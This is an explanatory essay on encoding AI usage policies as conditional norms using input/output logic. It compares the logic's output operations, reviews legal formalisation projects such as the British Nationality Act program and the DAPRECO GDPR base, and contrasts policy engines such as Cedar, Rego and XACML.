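*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopts pairs for AI rules partly because of Jørgensen's dilemma. The other, more practical reason is that several standards already put legal text into a form that programs can read, but none of them defines which obligations a rule produces from a given set of facts, or when.

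### From facts to obligations

The simplest version of the machine is simple-minded output, or out1. Let G be the set of norms and A the set of facts, and let Cn(A) be everything that follows logically from A. Then

out1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Cn(A) expands the facts. If the record says "the user is a nurse, and every nurse is a clinician", a rule about clinicians should apply even though nobody entered "the user is a clinician" separately.
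2. G(Cn(A)) looks up each norm whose body is among the expanded facts and collects its head.
3. The outer Cn adds everything that follows from the collected heads.

Suppose the assistant is about to respond and we use R1 to R3 to work out what the policy requires, without entering any facts. The expanded facts are then only the logical truths. The body of R1 is a logical truth, so R1 yields ¬d. R2 and R3 are not triggered, because neither d nor ¬d is a logical truth. The output is Cn(¬d), which means the assistant must not state a dose.

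The second step is detachment, which derives an actual obligation from a conditional norm and its condition. In *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, Parent and van der Torre (2014) call it the one assumption that hardly anyone can challenge, since someone who says "if a then x" and refuses to accept x when a holds has probably not understood the word "if". Hage had to add a constraint to classical logic to get from a rule about drivers to Carol's duties, but here the definition of output already includes that step.

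Detachment, the step from "x is obligatory given a" and the fact that a holds to "x is obligatory", is less automatic in the main rival treatment of conditional obligation. That treatment ranks worlds from better to worse and counts "x is obligatory given a" as true if x holds in the best worlds where a holds. If a is an emergency, for example, the present emergency may be far from the best one, so what holds in the best one doesn't settle what anyone must do now. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this failure of detachment the main drawback of the approach.

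### Feeding outputs back in

The result for R1 to R3 includes no obligation about the pharmacist warning. One would expect it to include "no warning", because the assistant must not state a dose and R3 requires a response without a dose to leave the warning out. Simple-minded output doesn't produce this obligation because it derives ¬d as an obligation, and R3 applies only when ¬d is a fact.

Reusable output, or out3, returns obligations to the machine as further inputs. Its official definition is

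out3(G, A) = ∩{Cn(G(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)}.

Here B is any set of statements that contains the facts, everything that follows from its own members, and the head of every norm that its members trigger. The sign ∩ means that the operation keeps only what all such sets deliver. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, also give an equivalent step-by-step version, in which the machine runs again and again until nothing new comes out. For the health assistant it takes three rounds:

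| Round | Inputs | Norms that apply | Obligations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | R1 | ¬d |
| 2 | ¬d | R1, R3 | ¬d, ¬w |
| 3 | ¬d, ¬w | R1, R3 | ¬d, ¬w |

So reusable output adds "leave the warning out".

Whether that is right depends on what the list is for. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *The Input/Output Logic Framework*, justify feeding outputs back as a kind of supposition, in which we suppose that what we already see as desirable holds and find out what else would then be desirable. This makes sense for an assistant that is planning a response and intends to keep R1.

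Reusable output makes less sense when someone else has to comply with one of the rules. Suppose the terms of service require users to be adults, and another rule requires the assistant to answer adults' questions about medicines and alcohol in full. Under reusable output, "the user is an adult" follows from the first rule and becomes an input to the second, so the assistant must answer in full even if the user is twelve. Pigozzi and van der Torre's list of open challenges for deontic logic includes how to derive obligations for one agent who can't assume that the others comply.

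Doubts arise even with a single agent. Parent and van der Torre take an example from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. Under reusable output, it follows that you ought to eat heartily, which is bad advice for someone who doesn't exercise. Their alternative keeps the earlier obligation attached to the later one, so the conclusion is "exercise hard and eat heartily", and no part of it can be derived from it separately. For R1 and R3, the same logic gives "state no dose and leave the warning out", but doesn't separately require a response to omit the warning. This seems the safer reading for a usage policy, since nobody would want an assistant that has already stated a dose to cite R3 as a reason for leaving the warning out.

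### Reasoning by cases

Simple-minded output has another gap when the facts are incomplete. Suppose the company adds two rules that require the pharmacist warning, one for users who are pregnant and one for users who take blood thinners. A user writes that one of these applies to her but she would rather not say which. Neither condition follows from what she wrote, so out1 returns nothing from either rule, although the warning is due whichever one applies.

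Basic output, or out2, handles this by going through every way of completing the facts:

out2(G, A) = ∩{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}.

A complete set V contains a definite answer to every question the letters can express. (For technical reasons, the set of all formulas also counts as complete.) Every complete set that fits the user's message includes pregnancy or blood thinners, so every such set produces the warning, and the operation keeps it.

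Basic reusable output, out4, does both jobs at once. It considers only those complete sets that also contain the head of every norm they trigger:

out4(G, A) = ∩{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2026) gives a small example that needs both reuse of outputs as inputs and reasoning by cases. One norm requires anyone who parks to get a ticket or a fine, and two more require payment, one for tickets and one for fines. Given only that someone has parked, out4 yields the obligation to pay. Without reuse, "a ticket or a fine" is never used as an input, and without reasoning by cases, it triggers neither payment rule.

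Another of Steen's examples separates all four operations. The norms are (a, x), (b, y) and (x ∨ y, z), where ∨ means "or". The table lists what each operation delivers, leaving out consequences of the listed items:

| Operation | Facts: a, b | Fact: a ∨ b |
|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | x, y | nothing |
| out2, basic | x, y | x ∨ y |
| out3, reusable | x, y, z | nothing |
| out4, basic reusable | x, y, z | x ∨ y, z |

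Steen prints the third norm as (x ∧ y, z), apparently by mistake. If the condition used "and", z would be missing from the bottom right cell, because a might hold without b, and then nothing would require y.

### Deriving rules from rules

A policy team may want to know what its rules commit it to before any facts are in. For this, Makinson and van der Torre give rules that turn pairs into further pairs:

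| Rule | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SI, strengthening the input | from (a, x) to (b, x), if b implies a | "Never state a dose" gives "In an emergency, state no dose." |
| WO, weakening the output | from (a, x) to (a, y), if x implies y | "Given a dose, add the warning" gives "Given a dose, add the warning or a joke." |
| AND | from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y) | "Given a dose, add the warning" and "Given a dose, name the source" give "Given a dose, do both." |
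| OR | from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x) | The rules on pregnancy and blood thinners give one rule for "pregnant or on blood thinners". |
| CT, cumulative transitivity | from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y) | R1 and R3 give "In any case, leave the warning out." |

Simple-minded output corresponds to SI, WO and AND. Adding OR gives basic output, adding CT gives reusable output, and adding both gives basic reusable output. In each system, the starting pairs also include the trivial pair (⊤, ⊤). The pair (a, x) is derivable with the rules for an operation exactly when that operation outputs x for input a.

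SI makes every rule strict, so R1 covers emergencies and verified clinicians, whatever its author intended. WO brings back Ross's oddity, since anyone who states a dose is again obliged to "Add the pharmacist warning or publish the user's medical history". Denying that norms have truth values doesn't remove that inference, because it comes from applying classical Cn to the heads in the last step. The logic that Parent and van der Torre built for Broome's example removes it by dropping WO, which they had to do anyway because WO would derive "eat heartily" from "exercise hard and eat heartily".

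So inference rules for pairs are judged against a definition of output, and there are several such definitions. The classical test, that a rule never leads from truth to falsehood, doesn't apply to pairs. Jørgensen asked how one command can follow from others. Here it follows relative to an output operation, which somebody has to choose by considering what the policy's author meant.

### Keeping the facts out of the output

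None of the four operations automatically returns its inputs. Given the fact e, R4 produces d but not e. This is correct because the output lists what ought to be the case, and the fact that there is an emergency does not mean there ought to be one. Makinson and van der Torre call the returning of inputs "throughput" and leave it out of their basic systems.

Logics that rank worlds accept the principle "given a, it ought to be that a." It is an axiom in the system that Pigozzi and van der Torre describe, since a trivially holds in the best worlds where a holds. The axiom implies that an assistant ought to state a dose, given that it states one. Logicians treat such formulas as harmless, but a program that lists an assistant's duties should filter them out.

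Keeping the input separate from the output matters most when the assistant breaks a rule. Suppose the policy contains only R1 and the assistant has stated a dose. The input is d and the output is Cn(¬d). These contradict each other, but no step of the calculation combines them. The programmer who gave a theorem prover both ¬d and d did combine them, and every statement followed. Parent and van der Torre define a violation as an obligation x in the output while ¬x follows from the facts. A checker can therefore get its compliance claims by comparing the output with the facts.

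Pairs also can't be used to reason backwards. In classical logic, e → d and ¬d together imply ¬e. If R4 were encoded as an implication, a solver given the fact that the response stated no dose would infer that the user was not in an emergency. None of the four operations allows this inference from the pair (e, d).

Pairs don't prevent contradictions in the output. If R1 and R4 are both in G and e is the input, the heads are ¬d and d, and the last Cn derives every statement from them. Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, gives the example of a self-driving car that should stop if a pedestrian is in the crosswalk and proceed if the light is green. If both conditions hold, any of the four operations outputs an obligation for the car to do everything. Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is constrained output, which drops norms until the result is consistent.

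### Listing obligations and testing one

Steen distinguishes two problems that a program working with pairs can solve. In the entailment problem, a user names a candidate, such as "add the warning", and asks whether it is obligatory in the situation. In the output problem, the user asks for all the obligations in the situation. An agent in a new situation needs this list, because otherwise it has to guess what might be required and could miss something important. Once it has the list, it can check the actions it is considering against it.

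Most earlier work dealt with testing. Steen wrote a program called rio (for "reasoner for input/output logic") that produces the list. The full output is infinite, since it includes every consequence of every obligation, so rio returns a finite basis, meaning a short set of formulas from which the rest follows. R1 to R3 would go in like this, with `~` for "not":

```
tff(semantics, logic, $$iol == [ $$operator == $$out3 ]).
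tff(r1, axiom, {$$norm} @ ($true, ~d)).
tff(r2, axiom, {$$norm} @ (d, w)).
tff(r3, axiom, {$$norm} @ (~d, ~w)).
```

The basis is `~d` and `~w`, by the definition of out3. If the file also contains a conjecture, rio reports whether that formula is in the output instead of printing the basis.

Internally, rio does ordinary satisfiability checking with a SAT solver, which does the same job as an SMT solver but only for propositional formulas, without numbers or other data types. For each norm, rio uses the solver to check whether the facts could all be true while the norm's body was false. If they couldn't, the norm applies and rio adds its head to the list. Simple-minded output takes one check per norm. Reusable output repeats the round until no further norm applies, which for 300 norms means about 45,000 checks at worst. Basic output is harder because rio has to find every minimal group of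 norms of which at least one must apply, and the number of these groups can grow exponentially with the number of norms.

Listing obligations can reveal some that nobody would have thought to test. Steen modelled a dispute from 2020, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. He entered nine norms, some reflecting the German court's view and some the European court's. With reusable output, rio returned only `$false`, the formula from which everything follows. With constrained output, it reported among other things that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodologically sound. None of the nine norms has that as its head. This result didn't settle the dispute, because the courts disagreed about whether the ruling was methodologically sound. Steen got a verdict only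 by ranking one court's norms above the other's.

As a tool for a company's usage policy, rio is still a prototype. It handles only propositional letters, so it can't express "every dose in the response has its own warning" without a separate letter for each dose. It doesn't support permissions, so it can't express R5. Steen concedes that direct methods are faster for someone who only wants to test candidates. He hasn't evaluated rio on a large scale, because only a few small benchmarks exist and no other system does the same job. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes the proof systems for input/output logics as relatively early-stage, about 25 years after the first paper.

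### Is a pair just an implication with a comma?

A sceptic may suspect that Makinson and van der Torre have avoided truth values only by changing the notation, writing (d, w) instead of d → w. Much of the mathematics, including some of their own, supports this suspicion.

Let the machine return its inputs, as if the policy contained a pair (a, a) for every statement a. Makinson and van der Torre proved that basic output and basic reusable output then become the same operation, and that this operation is classical logic:

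out4⁺(G, A) = Cn(m(G) ∪ A).

The plus sign marks throughput, and m(G), the "materialisation" of G, is the policy with each pair (a, x) replaced by the implication a → x.

R1 shows why. Basic output goes through every complete way of filling in the facts and keeps only what comes out in all of them. Take a case in which the response states a dose. With throughput, d is itself an output, R1 adds ¬d, and every statement follows from the contradiction. Such a case therefore has no effect on what the cases have in common. Only cases in which the assistant keeps all the rules affect the result, and these are exactly the worlds in which all the implications are true. If the assistant has in fact stated a dose, no such case is left, and the output contains every statement.

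Translations into modal logic exist even without throughput. In 2000 Makinson and van der Torre translated out2 and out4 into modal logic, the family to which standard deontic logic belongs, and said that as far as they knew out1 and out3 had no straightforward translation of this kind. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, found one for all four. They also showed that, for each operation, an obligation can be tested by checking whether a single propositional formula of manageable size is unsatisfiable. The problem is coNP-complete in all four cases, as is deciding whether a propositional formula is true in every world. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) translates in the other direction and embeds a world-ranking logic in constrained output, using the version of out4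 with throughput.

Makinson and van der Torre would not be much embarrassed by this, since they never claimed to have a new logic. *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2022) quotes their description of the project as "a way of using the classical one". The contents of the successful translations provide a better reply.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas use models with two kinds of world. Input worlds are ways the real situation might be, and the output world is an ideal one in which the assistant meets every obligation that applies. A pair (a, x) holds in such a model if, whenever a is true in all the input worlds, x is true in the output world. To turn this into one classical formula, they give each letter a separate copy for each world. With a single input world, R1 and R2 become

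¬d_ideal and d_real → w_ideal.

If the assistant has stated a dose, d_real is true and there is no contradiction. The translation works because it labels each statement as a fact or a requirement, the distinction the pairs were meant to preserve. Materialisation omits the labels and gives the right results only for the version with throughput, where facts and requirements are already mixed.

The labels also make the assumption behind reuse visible. For out3 and out4, the translation of R3 requires ¬w in both the ideal world and the real one. Reusing output means treating an obligation as something the assistant has already carried out, which caused the errors in the examples of the man on the sofa and the twelve-year-old.

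The operations also differ from classical logic when the facts contradict each other, as when a user reports an emergency and later denies it. In classical logic, any conclusion then follows, including "publish the user's medical history". Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas proved that in all four operations an obligation must also follow from the heads of the norms taken together. If the policy consisted only of R1 and R2, contradictory facts could trigger both and produce "state no dose" and "add the warning", but nothing about medical histories. The classical translation needs an extra clause to get the same result.

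So the sceptic is right that the pair notation isn't necessary. An engineer can get every answer that out1 to out4 give from an ordinary solver, provided that the variables for what happened are separate from the variables for what the policy requires. The variable "doseAllowed", for example, kept R1 from contradicting the facts in a solver. Writing rules as pairs protects the engineer from forgetting this separation, because R1 entered as a pair cannot assert that the assistant states no dose.

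Pairs also let the company decide which inferences to allow. Anyone who writes R1 as ¬d and R3 as ¬d → ¬w gets ¬w, because classical logic always chains implications and reasons by cases. With pairs, the company can accept reasoning by cases, which is hard to object to, and reject reuse. The policy doesn't specify whether R3 was meant for an assistant that will keep R1 or only for a response that has actually left the dose out, so the company then has to decide.

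## What attempts to formalise law have shown

Programmers were turning statutes into code long before companies wrote usage policies for chatbots. They have represented laws both as true-or-false statements and as generators of obligations. The best-known attempt used statements. In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a legal expert. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes the result. It was written in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules.

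### A statute that nobody can break

Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Slightly simplified, the Prolog version amounts to this:

```
x is a citizen  if  x's birth took place in the UK on date y
                and y is no earlier than 1 January 1983
                and z is x's mother or father
                and z was a citizen, or settled in the UK, on date y
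```

Under the Act, such a person "shall be a British citizen". "Shall" often signals a duty, but this section defines who is a citizen, so a baby can't disobey it. Once the section was in force, the statement "Anyone born in these circumstances is a British citizen" was true in UK law. Sadri could therefore enter that statement as a premise without repeating the mistake of the programmer who entered R1 as ¬d, because nothing a person does contradicts a definition of citizenship.

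The program works backwards from a question. Suppose a user asks whether Peter is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule that would make him a citizen and tries to establish each of its conditions, asking the user for whatever it can't derive, such as when Peter was born and who his father is. The user can ask why the program needs a piece of information and, at the end, how it reached its answer.

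Sadri mostly left out the amendments to other Acts, the offences and the decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion, so the program contains hardly any rules that a person could break. Where a discretion did affect citizenship, Sergot and colleagues turned it into a question of fact. For example, the Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special cases. They wrote one rule with the ordinary limit and another with the longer limit, which applies only if the Secretary of State has granted the extension. This discretion is a permission, but the program only has to check whether the Secretary of State used it.

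Even definitions caused trouble when they contained "not". Section 1(2) treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog counts "not Q" as true whenever it fails to prove Q, which is safe only under a closed-world assumption, where whatever cannot be derived is false. If the baby's parents are unknown, Prolog can't prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. That counts as showing the contrary, so the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. The team fixed this by letting the program conclude that neither parent qualifies only after someone has identified both, and then having it ask the user about each parent's status.

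The same section revealed a gap in the Act, which makes no provision for cases where somebody later identifies the parents and neither was British or settled in the UK. The program then has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen.

Sadri also had to revise earlier rules as she reached later sections. One section allows a child to become legitimate when its parents marry, so "z is a parent of x" had to become "z is a parent of x on a given date" in every rule that used it. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error. A program can derive theorems rigorously from axioms, but there is no equally rigorous way to show that the axioms match the statute.

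### The objection that clear rules are a fiction

By the mid-1980s, Prolog was in effect the standard language for legal expert systems in Britain, as Philip Leith recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. Leith, the best-known critic of this approach, argued in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* that the clear legal rule is a fiction. The sources of law support different interpretations, the rules have exceptions that nobody has written down, and judges can manipulate the rules. A program that contains only the written rules therefore misrepresents how law works.

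Sergot and colleagues had answered part of this in their article. They claimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning, and they had picked an Act too new to have any case law. Its vague terms, such as "good character", occur only at the lowest level of detail. The program assumes that such a term applies and gives a qualified answer: "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." In 2022 COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, took a similarly modest view in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, which describes the program as a proof of concept.

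This is a fair defence of the program, but it limits how far anyone can rely on the answers. They follow from the text of the Act and the user's replies, and a court could still disagree with them. A company is better placed than Sadri was, because it writes its own policy and can define "emergency" as narrowly as it likes. But a person or system still has to decide whether a particular message describes an emergency.

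### How a licence check makes someone a clinician

Section 1(1) is what legal theorists call a constitutive rule, which specifies what counts as what, for example who counts as a citizen. A regulative rule requires, forbids or permits something. All five of the health assistant's rules are regulative. However, R5 permits doses for a "verified clinician", and the company hasn't written the constitutive rule that specifies how a user becomes one.

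Suppose the company adds that a user whose professional licence passes a check counts as a verified clinician. With l for "the user's licence passed the check", the new rule is the pair (l, c). Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, in *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, keep such pairs in a set C, separate from the set O of obligations and the set P of permissions, and run the sets in order:

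| Stage | Input | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive rules (C) | l | (l, c) | l, c |
| Permissions (P) | l, c | R5: (c, d) | d is permitted |
| Obligations (O) | l, c | R1: (⊤, ¬d) | ¬d is obligatory |

The constitutive stage returns its input along with its results, because a later rule might depend on the licence check itself. The obligation stage must return only its results, because returning its input too would make the policy require the user to have passed the check. The result also makes the nurse's dose both permitted and forbidden, which shows that nobody has yet made R5 an exception to R1.

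A user who fails the licence check doesn't count as a clinician, so R5 doesn't apply, but nobody has broken the constitutive rule. The separation also makes the policy easier to amend. If the company decides that pharmacy students count as clinicians, it adds one pair to C without changing any of the rules that mention clinicians.

### What LegalRuleML leaves open

Software from different suppliers can share rules only if they agree on a file format. LegalRuleML is a standard format for legal rules, published by the standards body OASIS. In outline, with English in place of the inner tags, R2 would look like this:

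```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="R2">
  <ruleml:Rule>
    <ruleml:if> the response states a dose </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:Obligation> it contains the pharmacist warning </lrml:Obligation>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

Other tags link a rule to the paragraph it came from, name the person who bears a duty, or mark several interpretations as mutually exclusive. But Robaldo and colleagues write that the tags only encode formulas "in some logic", and the format doesn't specify which one. One program could read R2 as a formula of standard deontic logic and another could read it as a pair. Two programs could also read a file containing R1 and R3 correctly and reach different conclusions. One that uses reusable output would report that the assistant must leave the warning out, and one that uses simple-minded output would not.

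Even the tags for kinds of rule depend on convention. Robaldo and colleagues tag every rule in their collection as a constitutive statement, including the obligations and permissions, and record each rule's kind in a separate "context" tag. A program that read only the statement tag would treat "the processor must notify the controller" as a definition.

### The GDPR as 966 formulas

That collection, the DAPRECO knowledge base, covers much of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. It contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. It omits Articles 51 to 76, which deal with the supervisory authorities, because the team wanted to check the organisations that handle personal data.

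The formulas use reified input/output logic, which combines the pairs of Makinson and van der Torre with a way of treating events and states as objects. Ordinarily, blond(John) means that John is blond. In the reified version, blond′(e, John), e stands for John's being blond, which may or may not be real. A separate statement, RexistAtTime(e, t), is needed to assert that e is real at time t. A formula for "John wishes to be blond" can therefore assert that the wish is real without asserting that John is or isn't blond.

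A single formula can use such objects to require a warning for each dose in a response. The explicit times matter because laws change. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and earlier breaches fall under the national laws it replaced. The health company would also need explicit times if it deleted R1 at noon and an auditor then examined the eleven o'clock response.

Reification also allows rules about other rules, which plain pairs handle badly. Under Article 17(2), an organisation that has published personal data and is obliged to erase them must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data. Robaldo and colleagues express the condition that the organisation is obliged to erase the data with a predicate, Obliged′, which applies to a person and an action. They pair each obligation with a constitutive rule that states when somebody has it.

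"This organisation is obliged to erase the data" is true or false, so it is a norm-proposition, and here it is an input to another norm. This is consistent with the theory, because the norm remains a pair without a truth value. But a system designed to keep norms and statements apart then has to store many norms in both forms, and whoever amends the pair must remember to amend the constitutive rule too.

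The team also rejected reasoning by cases. Suppose that killing a dog and robbing a bank each carry two years in prison, and John has certainly done one of them, but nobody can establish which. Reasoning by cases implies that he must serve two years. Robaldo and colleagues object that in law an obligation applies only if there is evidence of what he did. Under the same restriction, the user who is either pregnant or taking blood thinners would not get a warning that she needs in either case. A court has reason to demand proof before it punishes someone, whereas an unnecessary medicine warning does very little harm, so a usage policy should probably not adopt this restriction.

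DAPRECO partly meets Leith's objection, because it can record disagreements about interpretation. One of its constitutive rules is that unauthorised access to personal data counts as a data breach. To show how the system would handle a dispute, the team invented three court rulings. One court accepts the rule, another rejects it, and a third accepts it except when the access was part of a security test. Each ruling becomes a set of constitutive rules, and a tag marks the sets as alternatives. An auditor still has to choose one set before checking compliance.

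### One sentence about ties

Robaldo and colleagues use a very simple rule to introduce their notation: anyone who has no tie on, or who is blond, ought to leave the room. In propositional logic, for one person at one moment, the pair would be (no tie ∨ blond, leave). The full version, with k for the tie, is:

```
for every person x and time t:
(  there are eo, en, eb, ew and k with
      RexistAtTime(eo, t) ∧ or′(eo, en, eb) ∧ not′(en, ew)
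      ∧ wearing′(ew, x, k) ∧ tie(k) ∧ blond′(eb, x) ,
   there is el with
      RexistAtTime(el, t) ∧ leave′(el, x, Room)  )  ∈ O
```

The condition is easiest to read from its last line upwards:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| blond′(eb, x) | eb is x's being blond. |
| wearing′(ew, x, k) ∧ tie(k) | ew is x's wearing k, and k is a tie. |
| not′(en, ew) | en is the fact that ew is not the case. |
| or′(eo, en, eb) | eo is the fact that en or eb, or both, is the case. |
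| RexistAtTime(eo, t) | eo is real at time t. |

The part after the comma is the requirement that el, x's departure from the room, actually takes place at time t. The final "∈ O" means that the pair is one of the obligations.

"Not" and "or" have become names of relations between objects, so a program can use them only if somebody defines them. The definition that Robaldo and colleagues print for or′ allows inference from the combined fact to its parts: if eo is real, then en or eb is real. To apply the rule to a blond man, a program also needs the reverse inference, from "he is blond" to "he is blond or tieless". Because of where the tie appears in the formula, the condition is only that there is some tie x is not wearing. Read literally, the formula therefore seems to apply to a man who is wearing one tie and has left another at home.

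Copying the formula can also introduce errors. James Wiles reproduces it in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but with "∧" in place of the comma. This turns the pair into a single statement that certain people are tieless or blond and are leaving. It no longer separates the condition from the requirement, and the whole approach depends on that separation.

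Wiles considers the formula faithful but thinks "no lawyer will ever write it". Wiles tried having a language model write such formulas instead, but the model introduced errors of its own. Robaldo and colleagues are more hopeful about lawyers writing formulas. Their rules are mostly flat lists of simple conditions, and they built an editing tool in which a person adds the conditions one at a time, while specialists in logic handle the definitions. There is little evidence for either view. The DAPRECO team planned to use questionnaires to check whether legal and technical experts agreed with the formulas, and noted that no method yet existed for evaluating such logical representations.

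The team acknowledged that the knowledge base was not ready for practical use. The formula for the GDPR's "clear and plain language" requirement uses a predicate for clearness that is as vague as the original wording. The knowledge base also lacked software to derive obligations from its rules, and little such software exists even years later. Steen calls DAPRECO a typical application for automated reasoning with input/output logic, but finds that few programs do such reasoning. Steen's own program, rio, handles only propositional formulas, so it can't run DAPRECO's.

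### A contract for a robot guard dog

Wiles implemented the core of reified input/output logic in Wolfram Language, a programming language built around rewriting symbolic expressions. Its basic rewrite rule, `a -> b`, looks like a pair. To show how this might govern an AI system, Wiles wrote a contract for an imaginary guard dog robot named Fluffy. The robot must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or its maker receives a poor rating. It must stay within 200 metres of the home, and it may use its taser.

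Three short functions represent the contract, and Wiles ran them on five scenarios:

| Scenario | Stop the person? | Stay within 200 m? | Use the taser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, person at 80 m | obligatory | obligatory | permitted |
| Night, person at 150 m | no obligation | obligatory | not permitted |
| Day, person at 150 m | no obligation | obligatory | not permitted |
| Robot at 250 m | not computed | violated | not computed |
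| Taser condition met | not computed | not computed | permitted |

The outputs are readable, and a control system could act on them. They also mix different kinds of answer. The function returns an obligation while the robot is inside the boundary, but a compliance claim once it is outside.

All five results match what Wiles expected, but they are weak evidence for the method. The functions are ordinary if-then-else code, without the chaining of constitutive and regulative rules that reified input/output logic provides. No scenario puts a person within 100 metres by day, so none tests whether the duty to stop people is limited to the night. The contract permits the taser without conditions, but the code takes an unnamed condition as input and grants permission whenever the tester enters "true". The code also omits the clause about the poor rating. These discrepancies arose when someone translated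 three English sentences into three functions, although Wiles presents the rules that the robot runs as the contract itself, with no separate step in which developers approximate it.

Wiles's original tests were also faulty. They reported failures for correct outputs because they compared every output in a scenario with a single expected conclusion.

Wiles acknowledges larger limits. The program works from snapshots of the facts, whereas a working robot would need to update them constantly. The program can't resolve conflicts between obligations or work out what the robot should do after breaking a rule. It doesn't make the robot comply, and it doesn't specify whether "stop" means warn, block or tackle. Perception errors would add to these problems. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm constrained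 by formal rules obeyed them in 64.7% of runs, and in 88.7% once the planner left a safety margin for perception errors.

### Where formalised law already works

The Nationality Act program, DAPRECO and the guard dog are all demonstrations. After the Nationality Act, the group at Imperial College London also experimented with formalising part of the Immigration Act 1971, rules on government grants to industry and a large company's pension regulations. According to Wiles, the clearest success in everyday use is tax software. Its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, its reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and each figure can be traced to a document. Wiles gives no error rates, but observes that when tax software produces an illegal result, it is usually because somebody manipulated how real events were classified for the accounts, not because the calculation was wrong.

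Tax law, like the Nationality Act, consists mostly of definitions, of terms such as income and allowable expenses, which determine the amount a taxpayer has a duty to pay. Software can treat these definitions as true and compute the amount without any theory of obligation.

Parts of the health assistant's policy can be formalised in the same way. A register either lists a licence number or it doesn't, and the policy can define a "verified clinician" as someone whose number is listed. But deciding whether "my son swallowed some of my tablets and seems sleepy" describes an emergency takes judgment, as does deciding whether a dinner was a business expense.

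## What policy engines compute when they decide on an action

When an employee tries to open a shared file or a program tries to read a customer database, a policy engine often decides whether to allow it. A policy engine is software that evaluates rules written as code. It takes a description of the request and returns a decision such as "permit" or "deny". In the terms of input/output logic, the engine is a generator because it turns facts into something that is neither true nor false. But it generates a decision about one proposed action, whereas Makinson and van der Torre's operations generate a list of obligations.

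### From a request to a decision

Suppose the health assistant looks up doses with a tool called `getDose`, and the company wants an engine to check each call. Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon, describes a request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource and context (any other data). A literal translation of R1 and R5 would be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"getDose", resource);

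permit (principal, action == Action::"getDose", resource)
when { principal.verifiedClinician };
```

The engine tests each rule against the request and gets "true", "false" or "error". "True" means only that the rule's conditions fit the request, so a prohibition can evaluate to true without being a true statement. The decision is Allow if at least one `permit` rule fits and no `forbid` rule does. Otherwise, including when no rule fits, the decision is Deny.

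Both rules apply to a verified clinician's request, so the engine refuses it and R5 has no effect. To make R5 an exception, the author has to end the `forbid` rule with `unless { principal.verifiedClinician }`. The `permit` rule has to stay because an `unless` clause only narrows a prohibition and doesn't grant access, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* points out.

Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, leaves more to the author. Its language, Rego, has no built-in notion of permitting or forbidding. Rules give values to names, and the author picks the names:

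```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "getDose"
    input.user.verified_clinician
}
```

When the company's software queries `allow`, it gets "true" for a verified clinician and "false" for anyone else. Without the first line, the result for everyone else would be "undefined", and the software would have to handle that case itself. A literal translation of R1 and R5 would fail differently than in Cedar. One rule would set `allow` to false for every dose lookup, and another would set it to true for clinicians. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a name like `allow` can hold only one value at a time, so the engine would return an error for a clinician.

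XACML, the Extensible Access Control Markup Language, is an older standard than LegalRuleML and is also published by OASIS. It separates the decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the enforcement point, which allows or blocks the action. Each rule has a target, an optional condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. The policy author picks an algorithm for combining the rules' results. If one rule permits giving the clinician a dose and another denies it, she gets the dose under "permit overrides" but not under "deny overrides".

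The three systems differ most in the awkward cases:

| Case | Cedar | Rego | XACML |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule fits | Deny | undefined, or the author's default | usually NotApplicable |
| A condition can't be evaluated | skips the rule and reports the error | usually undefined, so the rule doesn't apply | usually Indeterminate, if the rule could have changed the result |
| A permission and a prohibition both fit | Deny | depends on how the author combined them | depends on the chosen algorithm |

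The middle row matters for safety. Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids dose lookups for patients under 12, and a clinician's request omits the patient's age. In Cedar, the comparison produces an error, so Cedar skips the prohibition and allows the call under the clinician's permission. Under "deny overrides", XACML returns Indeterminate instead, because the failed rule might have produced a Deny.

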